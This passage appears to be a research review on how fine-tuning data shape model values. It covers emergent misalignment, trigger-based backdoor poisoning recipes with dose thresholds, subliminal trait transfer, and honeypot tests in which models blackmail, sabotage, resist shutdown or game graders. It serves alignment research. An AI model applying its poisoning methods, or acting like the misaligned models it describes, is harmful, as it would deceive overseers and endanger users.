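Training signals that carry little information can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, it became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number, so the details of the misbehaviour must have come mostly from the model. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which bad medical or security advice in the prompt, without any training, produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, though insecure code did not. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can only bring out what is already in the model.

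*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining. Adding those early directions to the finished assistant's activations still changes how strongly it shows the traits.

The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. This fits the idea that the helpful assistant is still available to the model and has the higher prior probability. But the result is harder to explain if the learner gives every example equal weight, because 120 examples could then cancel 6,000 only if each was much stronger evidence or if the bad character was only slightly more probable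 than the helpful one. The order of the examples probably matters too, as it did in some of the poisoning experiments.

### Removing a persona during training

If fine-tuning works by selecting an existing character, a model that cannot represent that character during training should not become broadly misaligned. Nadaf tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

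Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including code and medicine, and each time kept the four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space that captured most of the difference. The overlap between fields was 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would give 0.0008. The model therefore represented recklessness similarly in all four fields.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these persona directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero across 83 test questions. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

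Nadaf acknowledges a serious limitation of this result, which is that the model also failed to learn the narrow task. It gave bad advice in the trained subject about 90% of the time without the intervention and never with it. The model could hardly have generalized a behavior it had not learned. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona, so blocking the persona would also block the advice. But the intervention might also work by making the model unable to represent bad speakers in general. The random control does not settle which explanation is right, because it matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the model's activity they carried.

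Removing the directions had less effect once the model was already misaligned, reducing its misaligned answers by only 36%. Either the persona matters more for acquiring the disposition than for acting on it, or the intervention itself is weaker after training.

Nadaf contrasts selection with accumulation, in which training on the narrow task changes other behaviour as a side effect, because it moves parameters that happen to govern both. The two accounts make different predictions about the variety of the training data. If examples are evidence about a character, the same amount of bad data should have a larger effect when it covers more subjects, because someone who gives bad advice on medicine, money, sport and code looks reckless, while someone who gives only bad medical advice may just know little about medicine.

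To test this, Nadaf spread a fixed budget of about 230,000 tokens over one field or four. Training on four fields raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging four separately trained models did. This favours selection, but the extra 12.6 nats were only about a tenth of the total rise. After training on four fields, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference could be due to chance.

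### Answers the model disbelieves

Bad advice is usually also false, so Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested in *Knowingly Wrong* whether falsehood alone could cause misalignment. They collected harmless wrong answers to questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level. When the training answers were about arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

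After fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer. The lower the probability the original model had assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects.

More nonsensical answers differ from milder ones in ways other than believability, so this correlation alone does not show that disbelief is the cause. In a second experiment, which tests this more directly, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent facts and wrote two datasets for each, both asserting a false version of the fact. For one dataset, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and for the other, to describe a coherent world in which it was true. They removed the instructions before training. Training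 on the coherent version made the model believe the falsehood more and, for 11 of the 12 facts, caused less misalignment.

Disbelief partly fits the selection account, because a speaker who says something false by mistake may be honest, but one who knows it is false is probably a liar. The same sentence would then be strong or weak evidence of bad character depending on what the learner already believes, and a teacher would have to know those beliefs to predict how many examples are needed.

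Two findings count against this reading. The researchers used directions in the original model's activations to measure how strongly each dataset expressed traits such as dishonesty. The two versions of the false facts scored about the same, even though their effects differed. Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, the opposite of the result for mathematics. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because their grader counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and the obviously wrong advice produced more absurd answers.

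The result also matters to developers with no hostile intent, who regularly train models on new facts that contradict what the models learned earlier. A model that repeats such an update without accepting it is in the same position as one trained on a falsehood. Ordinary filters give little warning, since a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

### Spread by resemblance

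Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads from the training data to whatever resembles them. A model that had simply become a bad character should instead misbehave wherever there is an opportunity. The researchers took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were merely instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned a model will be on individual questions.

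The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise, and reported results from the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for harmful answers, but this was not true of insecure code.

Their other tests are stronger evidence against a single evil persona shared by all datasets. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice or chat roughly halved the misalignment it caused. In one model, training on bad medical advice moved activations in a direction almost unrelated to the direction for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had moved in nearly the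 same direction, but all three had been trained on bad advice.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment spread in a model that had no characters to select. The researchers first used 12 ordinary datasets that combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks within the same topic. They then trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned. Training the model to give misaligned answers in one task and topic made it give more of them elsewhere, again mostly within the same task.

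These sequences contain no people and no harm, so a broad shift does not require a rich persona. The model might still have learned a general switch between the two kinds of answer, which would be a persona with a single trait. One result suggests that it did. For a hard task, the shift spread further when pretraining included more answers of the second kind, as expected if fine-tuning draws on something already learned.

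Resemblance and selection are compatible if the character depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear when a prompt contains cues from the training data. The models that called themselves Hitler only in one answer format are a clear example. If this is right, the prior odds of a character would differ from prompt to prompt, and the number of examples needed to change a model's values would apply only to a particular kind of question.

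### Why other models and other seeds matter

A random seed fixes arbitrary details of a training run, such as the order of the examples. If the outcome changes with the seed, a single run is not enough to establish the effect of the data. Of the 12 open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only two became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one of the two. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both, but its last safe checkpoint came after about 3,100 examples with one seed and 1,500 with the other.

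Two seeds give only a rough estimate of how often fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. If it did so in half of all runs, the two seeds would give different results half the time. If both runs are clean, the misalignment rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence, so the model may still be vulnerable. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler answers, with an added instruction meant to suppress the persona. When they later told the models to be funny in role-play, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so in 90% of replies.

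Whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned depends as much on the dataset as on the model. In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, nine open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters all became misaligned on every dataset in the study. The datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, by contrast, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of 13 such datasets, includes only those with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to be due to a shortage of data.

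The selection account may explain the gap between code and advice. A small model may link bad advice to a reckless doctor without linking a security hole to any particular kind of programmer. Nadaf's runs on insecure code are consistent with this. That 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code framed as course material. The course framing therefore did not reduce misalignment here, as it had in the experiment that first suggested the speaker's intentions matter.

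Another explanation for the gap is resemblance. The test questions read like requests for advice, so training on advice would affect the answers more than training on code, whatever the model infers about the speaker. Li and colleagues' reformatting experiment supports this, because changing the form of the data but not its content changed the result. Repeating the experiment on models of many sizes, with several seeds each, would help to separate the two explanations. If small models fail to recognise what insecure code implies, presenting it as advice should increase the shift in values less in small models than in large ones.

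## Experiments on how surrounding data change what examples teach

In the log-odds formula, each training example adds a fixed amount of evidence, whatever else the dataset contains, but the effect of a real example can depend on the other data. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported poisoned examples that had no effect on their own but planted a reliable backdoor once the researchers added clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

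### German from lists of numbers

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so these poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on various mixtures of the two and asked each copy ten everyday questions, with and without the name Michael.

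Copies trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the training set also had 100,000 clean lists, copies answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, adding clean lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

Clarke and colleagues tested whether the rise came from the longer training that comes with adding data. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the largest mixture produced no German, and 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0%. They ran this control only for the largest mixture.

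They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked when 35% were, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

The effect also appeared in three experiments whose poisoned examples openly show the odd behaviour, so it does not depend on subliminal learning. The table gives the highest rates from the main comparisons.

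| Experiment | With trigger, poisoned examples only | With trigger, clean examples added | Without trigger, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The second experiment used the archaic bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a nineteenth-century persona. In 600 poisoned examples, Michael asked for a bird and got an archaic name, while in 20,000 clean examples, James or Alice asked and got a name still in use. To check the effect of training length, the researchers trained Gemma on the same total number of examples for the same number of updates, but with only 100 poisoned examples. The persona then appeared in 7.7% of answers instead of 77.3%. However, the judge model counted too many answers as showing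 the persona. A person who reread 220 of those answers found a coherent persona in only 55.5%, and a stricter reader accepted 27.5% of a smaller sample.

The third experiment bears most directly on values. In the poisoned examples, the assistant games the way its work will be graded, for instance by answering a request for a definition with a string of keywords. The trigger was a system prompt saying that the only goal is to pass the grading script. Developers use such inoculation prompts to stop bad behaviour from spreading, on the theory that a model that misbehaves on request learns less about misbehaving unasked. All the training sets had 970 examples, so training length could not explain the result. With 20% poisoned examples and the trigger present, one model told a user whose niece might have swallowed a button battery to just wait. The rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers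 picked each run's worst epoch. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% under the same procedure, so the 6.7% for poisoned examples alone is only slightly higher.

For the fourth, the researchers took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in the corner. They then tested it on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which it had never seen. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data made the network six times as likely to label these as 7, even though it saw each patched training digit about 8 times instead of 38, because the number of updates was fixed.

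### Two features that always occur together

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, in which the learner divides the credit for a trait between two features. One feature is the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger. Let T be the part of the trait that the learner credits to the task and M the part it credits to the trigger, where 1 is the whole trait. If the clean examples involve exactly the same task, the learner minimises

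n_p(1 − T − M)² + n_c T² + aT² + cM²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is small when T and M add up to 1, because a poisoned example has both features and shows the trait. The second is small when T is near zero, because a clean example has the task without the trait. The last two terms are the penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that a network represents the task much more strongly than a mere name. Crediting the task then takes a smaller change in the weights, so a is much smaller than c. For illustration they set a to 50 and c to 1,500.

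Without clean examples, the minimum satisfies aT = cM, so the task gets 30 times as much credit as the trigger. Each clean example then acts like an increase of 1 in a, which gives

M = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

The everyday test questions contain the name but no list of numbers, so only M affects the answers.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credited to the task | Credited to the trigger |
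|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 6% |

More poisoned examples do not help the trigger, because the two features still always occur together, and it takes clean examples to separate them. But clean data cannot make up for too little poison, because M can never exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), as the last row shows.

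Two measurements support this account. Without clean digits, the network misread 83.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch, so it had learned to associate 7 with the digits rather than the patch. The researchers also measured how far training had shifted two German learners' activations in the direction that the German instruction produces. In the learner trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was small for every name, at 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. In the learner trained on a mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael and about 30 for the others.

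But the model wrongly predicts that poisoned lists alone will never work, however many are used. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after about 50,000 of them and did so every time after 200,000.

### The missing half of a teaching set

In teaching theory, the poisoned lists are not a teaching set for the backdoor because they fit both a rule about lists and a rule about Michael. Similarly, one positive example fits many thresholds until a negative example on the other side rules them out. The clean lists serve as that negative example. A version-space learner would need only one of them to discard the rule about lists, but the ridge learner shifts weight gradually and needs a number of clean examples comparable to c.

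The most useful negative example for teaching a threshold lies right next to the boundary, and clean examples also seem most useful when they are close to the poisoned ones. In a set of 5,000 bird examples with 4% poison, the persona appeared in 60.1% of Qwen's answers when the clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds, and in 39.8% when they gave other names from the same old book. When the clean data were general instructions, it appeared in at most 0.5% of answers. No German appeared, either, when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. In the regression, a partly similar clean example counts as a fraction of a full one, and an unrelated example counts as zero.

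The log-odds formula can also account for this if the rule about lists counts as a rival. Suppose the learner initially finds that rule 1,000 times as probable as the rule about Michael. Adding poisoned lists would not change the ratio, however many there were, but five clean lists that each favour the rule about Michael four to one would make it slightly more probable than the rule about lists.

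### Experiments that had the contrast built in

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference to a backdoor, which seems to contradict these results, but their training data always included examples from both sides of the boundary. Their fine-tuning sets matched every poisoned example with a refusal. Their poisoned pretraining documents had ordinary text before the trigger and gibberish after it, and the rest of the corpus supplied more ordinary text.

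In the regression model, the first clean examples matter much more than later ones. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the first 10,000 clean ones raise the trigger's credit from 3% to 69%, and the next 90,000 add only 7 points. An experiment that starts with plenty of contrast would therefore show little effect from adding more clean data. One could test this explanation by repeating the refusal experiment with the same poisoned examples but without the matching refusals. The model might still learn a backdoor, because it had learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiment began.

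When the poisoned examples have no trigger, clean data weaken their effect. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 pieces of risky financial advice and got misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the original model's rate. When they trained on the same clean data with 6,000 pieces of advice, each under an arbitrary tag that served as a trigger, the model gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. The advice could cause misalignment by itself, so the clean data confined the misalignment to the trigger but did not cause it.

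The share of poisoned examples may also matter more when there is no trigger. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, planted a general fondness for things such as the United Kingdom. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, and concluded that success depends on the percentage. The result could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were enough. Keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data would be a better test.

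### The minimum amount of poison

Even with 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor needed more than 400 poisoned ones to have any effect. Its final rate was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 70% with 1,500 and 72% with 5,000.

The threshold seems to depend on how the examples fall into batches. With 500 poisoned lists, training in batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German, even though it took more updates than training in the standard batches of 128. The backdoor began to appear when a batch contained about one poisoned list on average. Very large amounts of clean data therefore weakened it again. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor's rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. The regression model has no batches, so it cannot explain this. One poisoned example per batch cannot be a general requirement either, because the 250 documents that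 taught a 13-billion-parameter model to write gibberish were only about one per billion tokens.

The right surrounding data can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to teach a behavior. In one run with 2,500 poisoned lists and 97,500 clean ones, Gemma answered Michael in German 92% of the time. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it averaged 76%.

The same method can transmit something closer to a value. Clarke and colleagues trained a source model to seek power and give harmful advice only when talking to Michael, then had it write number lists. In training sets of 300,000 lists, the most effective mixture of poisoned and clean lists made the learner give misaligned answers to Michael 74.6% of the time, compared with 13.5% for poisoned lists alone. The rate also depended on which model wrote the clean lists. It fell to 33.6% when the original model wrote them instead of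 the misaligned one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a source model that it loves owls, have it write lists of numbers, and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B.

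Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect between models with independent starting points, and offered a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions a gradient step that makes one imitate the other's output also moves it towards the other in general, even when the output is unrelated to the trait. On this account, the number lists teach a learner about owls only if the same parameters govern how it handles owls and numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the learner acquires a direction in its activations that approximates the source model's instruction.

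Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number lists and counted how often the learner came to favour the animal more than every control model did. This happened in 97% of runs when both models were the same Pythia model, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. It happened in 19% of runs when the two Pythia models differed in starting parameters and data order, with a median rise of 0.8 points, and in 14% when one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

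Part of the signal may be simple enough for any model to learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only how often the source model used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained between identical Pythia models, and 5% to 36% remained in OLMo models.

In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated answers from a model that was good at counting letters improved this skill in a copy of that model's own base model. A model from another family reached only 9.5% accuracy after the same training, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training raised it to 80.9%. Complex opinions may be hard to transmit even between copies. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method failed to transmit the view that AI is superior to humans, and transmitted simple preferences in only one of four models.

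Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. The fondness that Draganov and colleagues planted passed to GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, even after they removed every answer that a judge model found suspicious. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and models can often spot, so this may be a faint version of ordinary teaching.

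In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected training data from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without having a model write any. They scored each pair by how much an instruction such as "reply in Spanish" would strengthen a model's preference for the preferred answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made other models reply in Spanish, including models from different families, although the data contained no Spanish. Each pair favours the behaviour only slightly, but the effects add up because the pairs were selected to favour it, whereas in a random selection positive and negative effects would mostly cancel. If 1,000 pairs each carry 0.01 nats of evidence in the same direction, together they multiply the odds by about 22,000.

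### Good examples that cause bad behaviour

Examples that are correct in one context can also teach a model to give bad answers in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (September 2026) fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then began to recommend keeping and sharing mobile app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers to such questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Advice on choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect, raising the share of misaligned answers to questions about fairness between men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

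This behaviour stayed close to the training subject, unlike emergent misalignment. The models trained on the privacy examples gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent-misalignment questions less than 1% of the time.

The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates probably overstate the risk from ordinary data. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a public dataset, the researchers also found 391 examples whose answers compare several options and pick among them, such as which vehicles to avoid for fear of a flat tyre. Training on these made models more willing to answer similar questions about groups of job applicants than training on 391 random examples did.

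Contrasting examples fixed the problem here too. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 examples of good answers about private data brought the privacy models back to their original rates. The models had learned from the research examples to keep and share data, but not when doing so is inappropriate. The 50 examples covered those cases, which a designer can do only by knowing where sharing and keeping data stops being appropriate.

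### The same data and a different learner

The number of examples needed to teach something therefore depends on the whole dataset and the learner, not just on the examples themselves. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model in two ways on the same 25,800 number lists from a source that loved cats, using the most effective learning rate for each method. When training could adjust every parameter, the learner named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they restricted training to a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each layer in only one direction, it did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods transmitted the preference strongly.

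They suggest that restricted learners favour simple solutions, and that liking cats is a simpler way to account for the lists than memorising them. In their other results, penalties on large changes also strengthened the effect, which fits this idea. This makes it hard to predict whether a stronger prior will raise or lower the number of examples needed, because a stronger prior holds the learner closer to its default but also rules out other ways of fitting the data.

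Whether repetition can replace new examples depends on the set-up. In Feng and colleagues' less restricted learners, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Clarke and colleagues got similar results from ten passes over 105,000 lists and one pass over ten times as many. When Tang and colleagues gave the learner the source model's full next-token probabilities instead of its finished text, a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

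Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal effects that depend on their combination, and reading a whole dataset is not much more reliable. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 examples each that induce behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Given samples of 64 such datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a behaviour correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct 86% of the time. Some effects may be small, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour rose measurably above its usual rate and appeared in at least three answers.

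## Experiments that instill values on purpose

An early experiment suggested that a designer needs very little data to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves, keeping the subjects varied and the style uniform. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and they tended to prefer it to the answer of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers chose a version of the model that had gone through the data between five and ten times, or about 160 to 310 updates at 32 examples per batch.

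Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. In machine teaching terms, this means the target was already close to the learner's default.

However, a helpful style is not a value, and the experiment barely tested values. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. With only ten malicious prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of safe answers runs from 26% to 88%. The prompts were also ordinary requests, which gave the model no goal that it could advance by doing wrong.

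### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested values more directly, using honeypot scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. The researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

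They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the training data contained only the resulting behaviour. In these transcripts, the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it explained its reasons more fully. This time the rate fell to about 3%.

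| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots resisted, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A refusal without an explanation is weak evidence of a value. An assistant that passes up a chance to sabotage a rival system may object to sabotage, or it may be busy with its assigned task. Both kinds of assistant would produce much the same transcript, so k in the log-odds formula is close to 1, and even 10,000 transcripts may provide little evidence. An explanation that altering the records would be dishonest is stronger evidence, because an assistant that objects to dishonesty is far more likely to give it than one that doesn't.

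The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instruction may have improved the transcripts in other ways. The difference is also one of degree, since the assistant mentions its integrity in passing in the example Kutasov and colleagues published of a transcript made without the instruction.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. None of the conversations were honeypots. In one, a security architect at a power company is considering letting automated defences affect more of the grid without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts with reasoning, which is about 28 times as much data. The power-grid conversation is about 850 words long,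 so if it is typical, the dataset had roughly 2,500 conversations.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. Training a model on situations that resemble a test can therefore make the test a poor measure of the model's values.

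The quality of the answers mattered even more than their subject. Claude drafted and revised each dilemma, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution provided. The misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19% when the answers were not rewritten, nearly the rate of the model that had no such training. Leaving the dilemmas unrevised raised it only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Tripling the amount of honeypot data lowered the rate only from 3% to 1%.

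Another experiment varied features of the training data unrelated to the value being taught. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 had consisted of plain chats without tools. The model could therefore have learned to behave well whenever a request was harmful or only in chats, just as the model in the German backdoor experiment could have learned to associate German with the name or with the task. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning scenarios in which a user asks for something harmful, then added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. These changes showed the model that the same rule applies outside plain chats. Misalignment on the honeypots then fell somewhat faster, although the users' requests were unchanged.

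### Documents that change the prior

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on the expectations about AIs it learned in pretraining, including those drawn from science fiction villains. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Ji and colleagues, cited in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

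A designer could try to change this fallback. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then on generic chats. Misalignment on the honeypots fell significantly, although the stories were not written with blackmail or the other honeypots in mind. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In runs with different amounts of text, a corpus of over 300 million tokens lowered the rate from more than 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million.

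Training on the documents used about 100 times as many tokens as training on the advice and left a higher rate. However, the two experiments began with different models and used different averages, so they do not show which method is better. The documents also work less directly, by changing what the learner expects of an AI before anyone shows it how to act as one.

The model learned the facts of the constitution less well when the researchers turned each document into a chat, with a user's question and an assistant's answer. They suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning from documents, whereas a chat answer full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness, so it did not work against them.

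Anthropic produced all these results by studying its own models, using training data that Claude wrote and tests that Anthropic chose. Outsiders cannot retrain Claude to check the results. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details of the company's training may matter in ways they have not documented.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

The best illustration of documents changing a prior is *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the open model Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations. In these conversations, an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Each copy had first trained on documents about a different specification. One specification attributed the cheese preferences to a fondness for affordable things, and the other to a fondness for American things.

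The two copies generalised differently after identical fine-tuning. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

The cheese conversations are equally probable under both values, so the learner could not work out which one is right from any number of them. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations involves the same ambiguity. Which value the learner favors therefore depends on its prior, which the documents had changed. The conversations still provided evidence against a third possibility, that the assistant has no general preference at all.

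The effect is less dependable than this example suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They asked whether the cheese conversations had a larger effect on models that had trained on the documents, which they measured as

(documents and cheese − documents only) − (cheese only − neither)

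where each term is how strongly a model shows the value. With two values and six models, there were 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, had an effect of 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. The documents often changed the models' values by themselves, in other words, but did not reliably determine what the models learned from the examples. Baines and colleagues used one seed per model and did not have all the original data and scoring code, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

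### Misalignment in two Qwen models

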